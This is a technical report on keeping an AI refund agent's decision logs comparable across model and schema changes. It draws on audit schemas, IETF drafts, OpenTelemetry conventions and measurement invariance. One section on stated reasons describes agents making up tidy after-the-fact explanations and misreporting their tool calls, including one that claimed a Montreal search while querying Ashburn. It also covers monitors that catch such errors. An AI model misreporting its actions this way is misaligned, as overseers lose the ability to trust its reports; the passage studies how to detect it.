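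The choice affects the manager's count. Staff approved 70 of June's 100 escalations and refused the other 30. If the shop records these decisions as overrides, a search for "escalate" in the output field finds nothing. If Dana's decisions have their own records, the same search finds all 100. Separate records are better for the shop, partly because the harness can then finalise the agent's record without waiting for Dana. The shop's documentation has to state which form it uses, since both would pass validation.

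### The fields that later comparisons depend on

Most of the fields above help someone investigating a single refund. The manager mainly needs six of them to compare June with July: the schema version, the decision type, the resolved model version, the configuration hash, the option set and the outcome. Of these, Solozobov's schema requires only the schema version, the decision type and the outcome (as "output").

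The schema doesn't fix the values of the decision type and the output, so one team could write "refund" and another "refund_request" for the same situation. Solozobov suggests prefixing values with the field of business, as in "fintech:credit_scoring". This prevents two organisations from using one name for different things, but they could still use different names for the same thing. The shop therefore needs its own list of permitted values with a definition of each.

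The resolved model version identifies the exact model that answered, whereas a general name may point to different models over time. The schema's published outline lists only a "model_id". A follow-up paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), lists a separate "model_version" for the same edition of the schema. The whole block about the model is optional in lightweight records, so a record can be valid without naming the model. The manager can work out the model from the date if the shop switches every request to the new model at midnight on 30 June, but not if it moves customers over gradually during July, while both models are in use.

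The configuration hash, which is optional at every tier, is a short code computed from the settings in force, such as the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. If the hash changes, the manager knows that the settings changed but can't tell whether someone corrected a comma or rewrote the refund policy. To look up what changed, the shop has to keep a copy of each configuration under its hash.

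The schema has no field for the option set. The nearest is an optional list of "alternative outputs considered (where available)", which can omit options the model didn't consider. Paying was open to the agent on 12 June whether or not the model considered it. In the record above, the option set appears among the inputs, where the schema accepts new types. This works, but a validation program won't report an error if a later release of the harness stops writing the option set.

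### What the record can't show about a model's choice

With a rule-based refund system, the record can show the whole decision. It lists each rule with its version and result (for example, "amount within limit: match; receipt present: no match"), so anyone can repeat the steps and get the same output. A neural network, as Solozobov concedes, doesn't produce such a list, so the record for order 5512 shows only the model's input and output. It describes what the agent was allowed to do but can't show how the agent chose among the options.

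This limit affects explaining more than counting. Answering the manager's question about escalations requires the situation, the options and the outcome, all of which the harness can record. If escalations have risen, the manager can find out where by comparing June's requests with July's, first those without a receipt and then those with one. The manager still won't know why the new model reacts differently to a missing receipt.

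Solozobov is more pessimistic about agents in his follow-up paper, where he rates four kinds of system by how many of the six field groups they can fill. Rule engines fill five by their nature. Agentic systems fill none because, he argues, they spread a decision over many steps and agents, scatter the evidence among them and leave unclear who is responsible. This rating fits a network of agents that delegate work to one another across companies, but it seems too harsh for the shop, which has one agent and a decision point it defined in advance. Still, the original paper excludes systems that produce open-ended outputs. The schema can record that the agent refused a refund, but has no place for the quality or tone of its letter to the customer.

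The evidence for the schema is slight. Solozobov is an independent researcher, and the six groups come from his own earlier framework. He uses published speed measurements for tamper-proof logs to estimate how much his larger records would slow them down, but he reports no benchmark of a working version and no use in the field. He claims, based on his own survey, that none of more than 25 existing formats covers models, rules, links between systems and governance data together. In a narrower comparison with five established specifications, one criterion is whether a format maps its fields to kinds of decay, which is his own idea. Nobody has yet shown that the schema's records stay comparable in practice, so it is best used as a checklist of fields.

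### Whether to record the agent's stated reasons

Solozobov's schema requires a written reason from Dana but has no field for one from the agent. By contrast, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026), a paper from Oracle's cloud division, proposes an Agent Execution Record that the agent fills in at every step. The agent records its intent (why it chose the action), its observation (what it concluded from the result) and its inference (what this means for its plan).

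In their example, an agent investigates a database that has stopped accepting connections. Its first intent is to rule out a fault in the address lookup. The lookup works, so the agent checks the programs that accept connections on three machines and finds that one is down. It then writes a second plan, which the record links to the step that prompted it. The final verdict lists the steps that support it, the explanations the agent rejected and the step that ruled out each one.

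Observability tools already let engineers read through a single run like this one. Vispute and Kadam want to ask questions across hundreds of runs, such as how often the agent changes its plan after the first step of a database incident. They argue that ordinary logs can't answer these questions reliably. After step *k*, typical agent software saves the state

S<sub>k</sub> = (M<sub>k</sub>, C<sub>k</sub>, T<sub>k</sub>)

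where M is the messages so far, C the framework's internal values and T the tool calls. The reasoning at the same step is

R<sub>k</sub> = (I<sub>k</sub>, O<sub>k</sub>, N<sub>k</sub>, P<sub>k</sub>)

with I for intent, O for observation, N for inference and P for the version of the plan. Two runs can have the same S and a different R. One agent may check the connection programs because they come next on its list, and another because it recognised an error code. The model's messages may mention the reason, but the wording varies from run to run, and a program that extracts it afterwards will make mistakes.

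The argument shows that the agent should state its reasons during the run if anyone wants them in a standard form, but not that those reasons are true. The agent that recognised the error code could still write that it was working through a list. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this and warn that an agent may make up a tidy story afterwards, fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases, or write more without adding insight because the prompt asked for an explanation. They also expect different model families to explain themselves in different styles.

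Differences in style are the most serious of these for the shop. Suppose the old model mentions the missing receipt in 60 of its 100 escalations and the new model in 85 of 100. The new model may give more weight to receipts, or it may just write longer explanations. The manager therefore can't assume the two numbers measure the same thing, even though the field's name, type and definition haven't changed.

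Vispute and Kadam defend self-reported reasons by comparing them to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful for audits. They also check what the agent did, using three recorders outside its control that log its messages to tool servers, shell commands and file changes. After the run, a program compares these logs with the agent's own record and computes a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score falls if the agent left out a call, invented one or misreported its inputs. In one such error from their own deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when it had sent a request for Ashburn.

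The check covers only actions, so a correct list of tool calls can accompany a false reason. Vispute and Kadam plan to have experts rate the stated intent of 50 randomly chosen steps, and to test whether agents that report ruling out a lookup fault actually ran a lookup. They also plan to test whether experts agree more often with verdicts in which the agent expressed high confidence. The paper reports no results from these tests, so it contains no estimate of how often the stated reasons are accurate.

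Other designs, including Faramesh and *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave the reasons out. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) share the concern about accuracy, warning that an agent's visible reasoning might differ from whatever produced its actions, but they keep the text so that investigators can look for contradictions between the two.

It makes sense for the shop to keep the agent's reasons in a separate field, label them as the agent's statements, and leave them out of any count that spans a change of model. Claims about facts are more useful because the shop can check them. If the agent writes "receipt missing", the shop can check the order system, and it can compare the share of correct claims between models. But even a correct claim doesn't prove that the agent escalated because of the missing receipt, since it might have escalated because of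 the customer's angry tone.

The timing also matters, because agents must be instructed to write structured reasons, and Vispute and Kadam believe that these instructions often improve the agent's answers. If the shop introduced the instructions in July together with the new model, the manager could not separate the two effects.

### What other formats fix and leave free

Solozobov considers Open Policy Agent's decision log the closest existing format to his own. Open Policy Agent is a rule engine, and by his account its log records an identifier, the time, the policy and its version, the input and the result. The log lacks fields for the model, human overrides and other systems involved in the decision. The operator decides what the input and result contain. In the shop, such a log could show how often the 100-euro limit held back a payment, but not how often the agent decided on its own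 to ask Dana, because no rule needs to run when it does.

Two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, deal directly with agents, but neither is a standard. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The IETF says drafts should be cited only as work in progress. Its tracker lists the March version of Sharif's Agent Audit Trail as an individual draft outside any publication stream. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

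Birkholz, Heldt and Steele updated their draft on 31 August 2026. It has attracted somewhat more attention within the IETF. A slide deck from the 125th IETF meeting presents it to the group that sorts new proposals. The IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists at least three other drafts that cite it, and one of these, an extension for storing agent sessions, depends on it.

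Sharif's draft fixes the outer form of each record. The August version has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and software version, one of seven action types and one of five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. The newest mandatory field, "record_phase", shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. This addresses Cowper's objection that a log could conform to the draft even if the software wrote it all after the run. If a gateway or another program wrote the record, the record must name it, so a reader can tell when the capture point has moved.

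The list of outcomes is short, but its definitions allow the same events to be counted differently. "Success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if the record was made before the action, but that the action worked if the record was made afterwards. A payment that the shop's check allowed and the bank then rejected is therefore a success in one record and a failure in the other. Escalations can be recorded either as an action of the type "escalation" or as a "decision" with the outcome "escalated", so a manager who searches for only one of these may miss the rest.

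The March version of Sharif's draft also shows how little a decision entry has to contain. It requires a category, such as "approve" or "reject", but gives only examples of categories, not a closed list. The confidence score, the governing policy, and the number of alternatives the agent evaluated are optional. That number would appear as "2", for example, without a description of the alternatives. The entry can include the agent's reasoning only as a hash.

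Birkholz and colleagues fix the structure of a conversation but leave its content almost entirely free. A record consists of an ordered list of entries, each of which is a message, a tool call, a tool result, a piece of reasoning or a system event. Each record must include a schema version and the main model's name and provider. Nearly every part of the record accepts additional fields of any kind, so that converting the agent's original log doesn't lose any information. The draft doesn't list the permitted types of system event, and it makes timestamps on individual entries optional.

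The format has no entry type for a decision. An escalation would appear as a message to staff or a call to the tool that sends such messages, and the shop would need its own rules for finding it. This makes the format closer to a well-organised transcript from which someone could later produce decision records.

| Needed for comparison | Decision Event Schema | Agent Audit Trail | Verifiable Agent Conversation Records |
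|---|---|---|---|
| Schema version | Required | No field | Required |
| Decision type | Required, values open | Required in decision entries, values open | No decision entries |
| Resolved model version | Model details optional in lightweight records | Optional | Model name required, but it may be a general one |
| Configuration hash | Optional | Recommended at the start of a session | No field |
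| Option set | No field | List of enabled tools recommended at the start of a session | No field |
| Outcome | Required, values open | Required, five values | Optional status of tool results |

Birkholz and colleagues give "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" and "gemini-2.0-flash" as example model names. The first includes a date and identifies one release, but a provider could update the model behind an undated name like the second without any change in the log. The Agent Audit Trail's list of enabled tools is close to an option set, but it applies to a whole session and omits choices that need no tool, such as refusing a refund.

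None of these formats requires all six fields. The shop could adopt any of them and require the missing fields in its own rules, which is less work than designing a new schema. The Decision Event Schema needs the fewest additions for the manager's purpose.

### Hashes or the original content

The record for order 5512 stores the customer's message only as a hash, as Solozobov recommends for personal data. Anyone with the original message can hash it again to confirm that the agent received that text, but the record alone doesn't reveal what the customer wrote. Sharif's March version goes further and forbids all raw inputs and outputs in the log. Birkholz and colleagues instead store messages, tool inputs and results as they are.

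If a record stores a hash instead of the original message, staff can't use the hash to answer a question that nobody thought of when the software made the record. Suppose that in September the manager wants to know whether damaged goods lead to more escalations than wrong sizes. Staff could read and sort June's requests if they had the original messages, but they can't sort the hashes this way, because even two messages that differ by one letter have unrelated hashes.

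Recoding old records like this is often the only way to repair a comparison. In the earlier example, the log showed 150 escalations instead of 100 because July's harness began to record every message to staff as an escalation. If the log contains the messages, someone can read the 150 and remove the 50 in which the agent only asked a question. This can't be done with hashes of the messages, so the two months would stay incomparable.

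Hashes also give less protection when a field has few possible values. If a field records only whether a receipt is "present" or "missing", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, unless the software mixes in a secret value first. Sharif's March version therefore treats hashed personal data as data that a customer may ask the operator to erase.

Operators can keep content usable and still be able to delete it in several ways. Sharif allows them to store the originals in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the record's identifier. Solozobov suggests encrypting each person's data with a separate key. To erase a customer's data, the shop destroys that customer's key, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact. The extension for agent sessions that builds on the Birkholz draft, described in slides from the 126th IETF meeting, extends vCon,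 a separate format for recorded conversations. It would let an operator remove a single entry with personal data and keep the rest of the trace.

Deleting records can distort old figures, depending on what remains. Under the March version of Sharif's draft, the operator replaces an erased record with a placeholder that keeps its identifier, time and original type of action, but always has the outcome "success". Suppose the agent escalated requests from 100 customers in June, and the shop logged those escalations as decisions. If ten of those customers later ask for erasure, a count in December finds only 90 escalations. July's customers have had less time to ask, so July's figure shrinks less. The shop can prevent this by saving each month's totals before it erases anything.

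The refund log works best when it is split by type of content. The amount, limit, receipt status, options and outcome should stay readable, because every comparison uses them and they reveal little about a person once the shop has removed the link to the customer. Messages and the agent's written reasons should be encrypted with one key per customer. The shop then has to decide how long to keep this text, since it can recode old decisions under a new definition only while the text exists.

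## How can a schema change without breaking comparison with old records?

The shop will probably have to change its first schema, for example to record the payment method, give a field a clearer name or divide escalations by cause. After each change, old records are in one form and new records in another. The manager can still compare them if a program can convert one form into the other without guessing, which depends on the kind of change.

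### What each kind of change does to old records

Adding an optional field interferes least with comparison. If the harness starts to record the payment method in August, June's records lack that field but are otherwise just as useful. OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Stability*, a set of rules for software that produces monitoring data, always allows such additions. The manager can't look up payment methods from before August, though, and an empty field in a later record could mean that no payment took place or that the harness failed to record it. Allowing the value "none" for cases without a payment would distinguish the two.

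Adding a permitted value can change the meaning of the existing values. Suppose the shop adds "pay_part" to the outcomes in August. Until then the harness recorded partial refunds as "pay", so from August "pay" covers fewer cases than it did before.

Renaming a field loses no information, because a program only has to replace one name with another. But different parts of a system switch at different times. Honeycomb's *Managing OpenTelemetry Semantic Convention Migrations With the Collector* describes a production system whose data contained 23,984 uses of the newer name "url.full" and 1,830 of the older name "http.url" for the same thing. A query for the old name would have found about 7% of the cases. Honeycomb also warns customers that after a rename, saved queries and alerts won't match new data until someone updates them.

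When a unit changes, the program can convert old values by multiplying them. If the shop moves from euros to cents, 140 becomes 14,000, and the program can also convert it back. Rounding makes the conversion one-way. If 8,200 milliseconds becomes 8 seconds, nobody can recover the other 200 milliseconds. The worst case is a new unit under the old field name. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a monthly newsletter from a vendor of monitoring software, reports such a change in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives monitoring data and passes it on, where one component switched its timings from milliseconds to nanoseconds. People tend to notice when a figure grows a millionfold, but they might miss a switch from euros to dollars, and converting those amounts would require the exchange rate for each day.

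Merging categories also lets a team convert records only from the old schema to the new one. According to Datadog, another Collector component used to report processor time for each core separately, but since July 2026 it has reported one total by default. A team can add up its old per-core figures to match the new totals, but it can't recover per-core figures from a total.

When a category is split, new records are easier to convert than old ones. Suppose the shop replaces "escalate" with "escalate_limit", for payments above the agent's limit, and "escalate_unclear". To compare the new records with June's, the manager adds the counts for the two new categories. The manager can divide June's 100 escalations into the new categories only because the records contain the amount and the limit, which show that 60 of them were payments above the limit.

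A changed definition is the hardest schema change to repair. In July, the harness counted every message to staff as an escalation, so it logged 150 escalations instead of 100. Dividing by 1.5 would give the right total for that July, but not for a month in which the agent asked staff more questions. If the shop can't recode the cases from the original messages, it can only estimate the effect by recording the same cases under both definitions.

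| Change | Old record into new form | New record into old form |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional field | Exact, but the field stays empty | Exact |
| Rename a field | Exact | Exact |
| Change a unit | Exact unless the new unit forces rounding | Exact unless the old unit forces rounding |
| Merge categories | Exact | Only if other fields hold the distinction |
| Split a category | Only if other fields hold the distinction | Exact |
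| Change a definition | Only by recoding from the original content | Only by recoding from the original content |

The shop can avoid most changes of definition by never giving an existing name a new meaning. To count every contact with staff, for example, it can add a field called "staff_contact" and keep the meaning of "escalate" the same.

### Backward and forward compatibility

Before a program converts a record, it must check whether it can interpret the record. Backward compatibility means that new software can read old data, and forward compatibility means that old software can read new data. The shop needs backward compatibility when its December report includes records from June. It needs forward compatibility if a report program written in June is still running in August.

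OpenTelemetry's *Schema File Format 1.1.0* sets out both kinds of rule for one format, the files in which OpenTelemetry describes changes to its schemas. The format's version number has three parts. The last part rises when a change is safe to ignore, such as a new section that has no effect on the existing ones. The middle part rises when the format gains something that older programs don't know, such as a new type of conversion. The first part rises when programs have to read the file differently. For a program written for version 1.1.0, this gives:

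| Version of the file | May the program read it? |
|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | Yes |
| 1.1.3 | Yes |
| 1.2.0 | No |
| 2.0.0 | No |

The format is therefore backward compatible within version 1, but forward compatible only for changes to the last part of the version number. This is stricter than telling old programs to skip whatever they don't recognise. The stricter rule makes sense because a program that skipped an unknown conversion would produce half-converted data without reporting an error.

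The shop could number its own schema in the same way. A June program can safely ignore the new payment method field. But if it reads the new outcome "pay_part", it may count the case as neither a payment nor a refusal, so it should stop and report the unknown version.

OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Schemas* gives schema version numbers, such as 1.27.0, no meaning beyond their order, while the file format says the first number should increase when a change can't be reversed. A step from 1.40 to 1.41 therefore doesn't guarantee that old and new data are compatible.

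### How OpenTelemetry converts records between versions

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for fields, used both by programs that produce data and by programs that read it. Without schemas, renaming a field would force all of these programs to switch at the same moment. OpenTelemetry designed its schemas so that each program can switch when it is ready.

The producer attaches a schema URL to its data. The URL ends in a version number, and everything before the number identifies the schema family, a series of related versions. The URL leads to a schema file that nobody may alter after publication, so a program can keep its copy for good. To create a new version, the project copies the latest file, adds a section with the new changes and publishes the result at a new URL. The newest file therefore contains the whole history.

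The reading program compares the data's schema version with the version it needs. If the data is older, the program applies the changes from each later version, from oldest to newest. Within a version, it applies changes for all types of data before those specific to one type, and works through each list from top to bottom. If the data is newer, the program undoes the same steps in reverse order. In OpenTelemetry's example, a producer on version 1.2.0 sends the field "deployment.environment", and a program that needs version 1.1.0 renames it to "environment" before storing it.

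Suppose the shop publishes schema files of this kind and renames one field twice. Version 1.0.0 calls the agent's choice "outcome", version 1.1.0 calls it "action" and version 1.2.0 calls it "agent_action". The latest file looks like this:

```
file_format: 1.1.0
schema_url: /schemas/1.2.0
versions:
  1.2.0:
    all:
      changes:
        - rename_attributes:
            attribute_map:
              action: agent_action
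  1.1.0:
    all:
      changes:
        - rename_attributes:
            attribute_map:
              outcome: action
  1.0.0:
```

A June record contains "outcome: escalate". The program applies the change for 1.1.0, which gives "action: escalate", and then the change for 1.2.0, which gives "agent_action: escalate". The file lists the newest version first, so a program that applied the changes in file order would try to rename "action" before that field existed, and then rename "outcome" to "action". The field would keep the name "action", and a query for "agent_action" would find no escalations in June.

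The version label matters as much as the order. Suppose version 1.2.0 also reuses the free name "outcome" for the final result after Dana's review. A September record might then contain "agent_action: escalate" and "outcome: pay". A program that ignored the label and applied both renames would turn "outcome: pay" into "agent_action: pay" and overwrite the agent's choice. Doing this to every September record would remove all escalations from the count. Never reusing a name, even after years, is safer.

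A program can convert records before it stores them or when someone queries them. The shop should convert them at query time and leave the stored records unchanged, because a converted record no longer matches its hash. Keeping the originals also lets the shop fix a mistake in the conversion and run it again.

### What the conversion leaves out

The file format covers few kinds of change. It can rename fields, events and metrics (a metric is a measurement tracked over time), and it can split one metric into several according to the value of a field. In the standard example, a metric for memory paging has a field with the values "in" and "out", and the split creates one metric for each direction. The split loses no information because the old data already recorded the direction.

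The format cannot express a new unit, a new permitted value or a new definition. OpenTelemetry deliberately kept the list of conversion types short and planned to add more only when needed. If the shop replaced the value "escalate" with "handoff", it would have to write its own program to convert the old records. The format also cannot express some of OpenTelemetry's own recent changes. According to Datadog, version 1.44.0 moved several web page performance measurements from an event's body into its attributes, which are its named fields. The same release changed some memory use measurements to a different metric type.

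OpenTelemetry's schema files don't even cover every rename. Honeycomb describes one missing rename, from "net.peer.name" to "server.address". OpenTelemetry left it out because the old name could refer to either side of a connection, depending on which side produced the record. A team that needs the rename has to write its own rule, using what it knows about its system.

The Collector's schema processor carries out these conversions. It leaves data without a schema URL unchanged, and data from code that developers have added by hand often lacks one. Honeycomb also found that the processor didn't convert old data to newer versions, because it fetched the schema file at the URL in the data. A file published with version 1.21.0, for example, can't contain the changes made in 1.27.0. The processor needs to fetch the file for the version the reader wants. Honeycomb meant to fix this before the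 processor moved from "development" to "alpha" status, and its documentation now lists the processor as alpha.

### Stable producers and the moratorium

OpenTelemetry's stability rules divide producers by how much they may change. Unstable producers may change anything at any time. A stable producer that sends no schema URL, called a fixed-schema producer, may add to its output but never otherwise change it, even if OpenTelemetry later changes the convention it follows. A stable producer that sends a schema URL, called a schema-file driven producer, may change its output if the change belongs to a released version of the conventions, a published schema file describes it, and the data carries the right URL.

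A moratorium prevents anyone from relying on conversions for stability, so the rules do not yet apply as intended. Until OpenTelemetry lifts it, schema-file driven producers are under the same ban as fixed-schema producers. OpenTelemetry kept the moratorium in a later copy of the rules.

The rules give no reason for the moratorium, but a discussion on the code-hosting site GitHub, *Clarify that schema transformations SHOULD overwrite input data*, points to one unsolved problem. Sometimes a conversion produces a field that already exists in the record, as in the September example above. The proposal was to let the converted value replace the existing one. Participants also considered skipping the conversion, or saving the existing value elsewhere first. One participant argued that a program needs a way to signal that it couldn't convert a record, and that OpenTelemetry should not lift the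 moratorium without one. The concern is fair, because if a program converts 95 of 100 records and passes on the other five without a warning, the reader will trust all 100.

OpenTelemetry has since decided to replace the format. The release notes for version 1.57.0 of its specification include OTEP 4815, an enhancement proposal for a second schema format. According to Datadog, the schema URL will lead to a resolved registry, a single file that fully defines every field, instead of a list of changes between versions. OpenTelemetry will retire the old format and its conversions. Datadog reported that the schema processor became the first part of the Collector to support the new files in June 2026.

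The new format is better for checking records. A program can use the registry to test whether a record is valid or to find fields that hold sensitive data, neither of which the old files allowed. Other organisations can publish registries that build on OpenTelemetry's, so the shop could define "escalate" in its own. The benefit for comparisons over time is less certain. Given the full definitions of two versions, a program can detect that "outcome" was removed and "action" was added, but it can't determine whether "action" is the same field renamed unless the registry records the link. Schema-file driven producers are also not yet permitted to rely on conversions that the project intends to retire.

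### The generative AI conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the most relevant to agents, and they have changed a great deal. The group behind them started in April 2024, according to the database company Greptime (2026). It first covered calls to language models and later added agents, tool calls, message content and quality ratings.

By version 1.36, enough software used OpenTelemetry's conventions that further changes would have disrupted many users. In *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, OpenTelemetry therefore asks existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep its current output version by default. Operators can switch to the newest version through a setting, which also turns off the old output.

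The freeze holds each library at its own version, so one may stay at 1.30 and another at 1.36. The setting "gen_ai_latest_experimental" selects the latest version that a given library supports. An operator who turns it on may therefore get a new format with the next library update, without changing the setting again. To know which rules a record follows, the operator would have to record the library's version with the data.

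OpenTelemetry made several schema changes between versions 1.37 and 1.41, and renaming fields restores comparability more fully for some than for others. The simplest change replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", which identifies the company or service behind the model. A program can rename this field in either direction, but renaming it doesn't make the values match. The current list has separate values for two of Google's services, Gemini and Vertex AI, and a general value for when the producer doesn't know which one it is using. An analyst can merge all three into "Google" but can't tell which service the general value refers to. Many providers can also be reached through OpenAI's interface, so the recorded provider may differ from the company whose model answered.

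The recording of conversations changed more deeply. OpenTelemetry used to produce a separate event for each message. In the newer form, one field holds a list of the messages that the model received. Suppose a model call contains the customer's message, the agent's request to look up the order and the result of the lookup. The old form records these as three events and the new form as one list with three entries, so a query that counts these events finds three before the change and none after it.

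Renaming fields can't repair this, because a conversion program would have to find the events that belong to the same call, sort them by time and build the list. If the log had lost an event, the list would be missing an entry, and nobody could tell. A program could also turn the list back into events, but the entries in OpenTelemetry's example of such a list have no times of their own, so every event would get the time of the call. The list field is also opt-in, so a team that wants to recode old decisions from the messages has to turn it on in advance.

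Version 1.41 split the definition of the "invoke_agent" span, the timed record of one call to an agent, into one for agents that run as a remote service and one for agents that run inside the calling program. Previously, a single definition covered both. Its span kind label was supposed to be CLIENT, but producers could set it to INTERNAL for an agent inside the program.

Converting new records to the old form is easy, because an analyst can count both kinds together. Using the span kind to convert old records to the new form is unreliable. The shop's agent runs inside the shop's own software, but its June records could properly carry either label, so sorting them by kind could put some of them among the remote agents. The shop can correct this because it knows where its agent ran, but someone with records from 50 companies can't.

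Datadog notes that the same release required every tool-call span's name to include the tool's name. A program can build the new name for an old record only if the record contains the tool's name in another field.

| Change | Can a rename repair it? |
|---|---|
| "gen_ai.system" becomes "gen_ai.provider.name" | Yes, for the field's name |
| One event per message becomes one list per call | No, a program has to assemble the list |
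| "invoke_agent" splits into two definitions | No, but an analyst can count both kinds together |
| Tool-call spans must include the tool's name | No, a program has to build the name from another field |

OpenTelemetry (2026) also moved the conventions to a separate repository, created on 5 May 2026, and the main project's page now contains only a notice of the move. The definitions in the main repository became deprecated stubs with version 1.42. Datadog explains that the group can now work without waiting for releases of the main conventions.

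The move itself changes no fields, but it may break the chain of conversions between old and new versions. In the old format, a program can convert data only between versions of the same schema family. If the new repository publishes its schemas at a new address, they form a new family, and no schema file will describe how to convert data from version 1.41 of the main conventions to the first version of the new ones. Someone would have to write that conversion separately.

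OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, two older sets of conventions for recording AI applications, use their own field names, which makes comparison harder still. In May 2026 the Collector gained a component that translates both into OpenTelemetry's names, so teams can switch without changing the code that produces their data. This helps teams that change vendors, as long as they record which version of the translator they used.

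### Are the generative AI conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry's page on agent spans and its overview, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, both give the conventions' status as "Development". OpenTelemetry also promised to add a stable version to its transition plan before declaring the conventions stable, and the plan on these pages has none. Business Tech Navigator, a technology website, claims that the group has released a stable specification in the new repository, but OpenTelemetry's pages don't support this.

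These pages date from before the move, so they don't show whether the conventions in the new repository are stable. Wang (2026) checked that repository in August for *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the AI software vendor TrueFoundry. The repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. The summaries of Datadog's newsletter up to October 2026 report smaller milestones but no stable release. The claim that the conventions are stable is therefore very probably wrong, and anyone who builds a decision log on them should expect more changes.

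### Freezing early or letting the format mature

Freezing a schema early makes records comparable from the first day. Users avoid the months when old and new names exist side by side, and their saved queries keep working. If OpenTelemetry had frozen its HTTP fields before so many programs depended on them, the system in Honeycomb's example would have had one name for a web address instead of two.

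But an early freeze also preserves early mistakes. OpenTelemetry expects mistakes when it first defines a convention, and its rules leave a fixed-schema producer no way to correct them. For example, if OpenTelemetry had declared the "invoke_agent" span stable with one definition for both kinds of agent, the records would have stayed consistent but ambiguous. Greptime argues that no fixed schema can capture an agent's reasoning over many steps. That seems right, but an outcome such as "escalate" is much simpler, and the shop can define it now.

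OpenTelemetry first published its fields for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, as a release candidate. Users could turn on the new fields and comment before the final version, according to OpenTelemetry's *Kubernetes attributes promoted to release candidate in OTel Semantic Conventions*. The core fields became stable with version 1.42. When Elastic, a search software company, contributed its own schema to OpenTelemetry, it promised to keep supporting the old schema in a frozen form, while further development went into the merged one. OpenTelemetry has also proposed making its software stable by default, with experimental features for users who opt in, though it was still inviting suggestions on how to handle changes in output.

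For agents, it is best to freeze a small core of fields early and let the rest develop. The shop can fix the six fields that the manager's comparisons depend on, using its own names and definitions. It can use OpenTelemetry's conventions for the surrounding detail, such as model calls and timings, and write a program that fills the six fields from that detail. When OpenTelemetry changes a name, only this program has to change. Every record needs to include the program's version number, because a mistake in the program would distort the counts just as a changed definition would.

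The shop should also test each new edition of its schema before using it. *Your Telemetry Has a Story*, a set of slides from the SoCal Linux Expo (2026), recommends treating a schema like a public programming interface, which nobody should change without notice because others rely on it. The slides present Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that can check a new edition against an earlier one. This check can catch a removed field, but a person still has to notice if "escalate" has changed meaning.

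Finally, the shop should not introduce a new schema on the same day as July's new model. If the schema changed in May, the manager would have a month of the old model's records under the new rules before the model changed.

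## Why can records stop being comparable when the schema has not changed?

Suppose the shop freezes its six core fields in May and keeps the same schema version for the rest of the year. In July it replaces the model, and every few months it installs a new release of the harness. Every record passes validation, but the manager's comparison can still go wrong because the system that produces the records has changed.

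### Measurement invariance

The comparison depends on measurement invariance, and a formula makes this condition exact. Let D be the agent's behaviour in a case, V the version of the system (the model, the harness and anything else that shapes the record) and R the record. The condition is then

P(R | D, V) = P(R | D)

The formula means that once an analyst knows what the agent did, also knowing the version doesn't help predict what the log will contain. It uses probabilities because chance can affect a record, for example when an AI model assigns the labels. R can be "no record", so the formula also covers gaps in the log.

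The idea comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits with tests. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Test scores are comparable across groups only if people with the same level of the trait being tested have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose an anxiety questionnaire is given in English and Spanish. If the Spanish wording sounds milder, Spanish speakers will agree with it more readily, and the two groups' average scores will differ even if their anxiety doesn't. Similarly, the same agent behaviour should have the same chance of producing each recorded value, whichever version of the system is running. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of AI models, where a prompt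 that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

The manager sees only how often each record occurs, which depends on two things:

P(R | V) = Σ<sub>D</sub> P(R | D, V) × P(D | V)

P(D | V) is how often the agent behaves in a certain way, which is what the manager wants to know. P(R | D, V) is how the system records that behaviour. In the earlier example, the agent escalated 10% of requests and asked staff a question in another 5%. June's harness recorded only the escalations, so the log showed 1 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.05 = 10%. July's harness recorded both as "escalate", so the log showed 1 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 15%. If measurement invariance holds and customers' requests are similar, a change in the log must come from the agent's behaviour.

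Psychologists also use weaker conditions, such as metric invariance. Under this condition, a one-point rise in the trait must raise the expected score by the same amount in both groups, but the groups may start from different levels. If July's harness added exactly 50 false escalations every month, the manager could still compare July with August, but not June with July.

Psychologists have to infer anxiety from answers, but much of an agent's behaviour leaves evidence outside the log, such as payments and messages in Dana's inbox. The shop's staff can take 50 runs from each version, use this evidence to decide what the agent did, and compare their findings with the records.

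### Choosing the unit of count

The choice of what to count can make a comparison misleading even if every record is correct. Suppose the old model makes 4 tool calls per request, the new one makes 8, and each escalates 80 of 1,000 requests. Both models escalate 8% of requests, but the number of escalations per 100 tool calls falls from 2 to 1.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
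| Tool calls | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Escalations | 80 | 80 |
| Escalations per tool call | 2% | 1% |
| Escalations per request | 8% | 8% |

A manager who divides by tool calls would conclude that the new model escalates half as often. To see why, let n be the number of requests, E the number of escalations and k the average number of tool calls per request. The rate per tool call is

E / (n × k) = (E / n) / k

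The escalation rate per tool call is the rate per request divided by k, the average number of tool calls per request, so it halves when k doubles and the rate per request stays the same. The same arithmetic can hide a real change. If k doubled and the new model escalated 160 requests, the rate per tool call would be 2% for both models, although the agent had become twice as likely to escalate a request.

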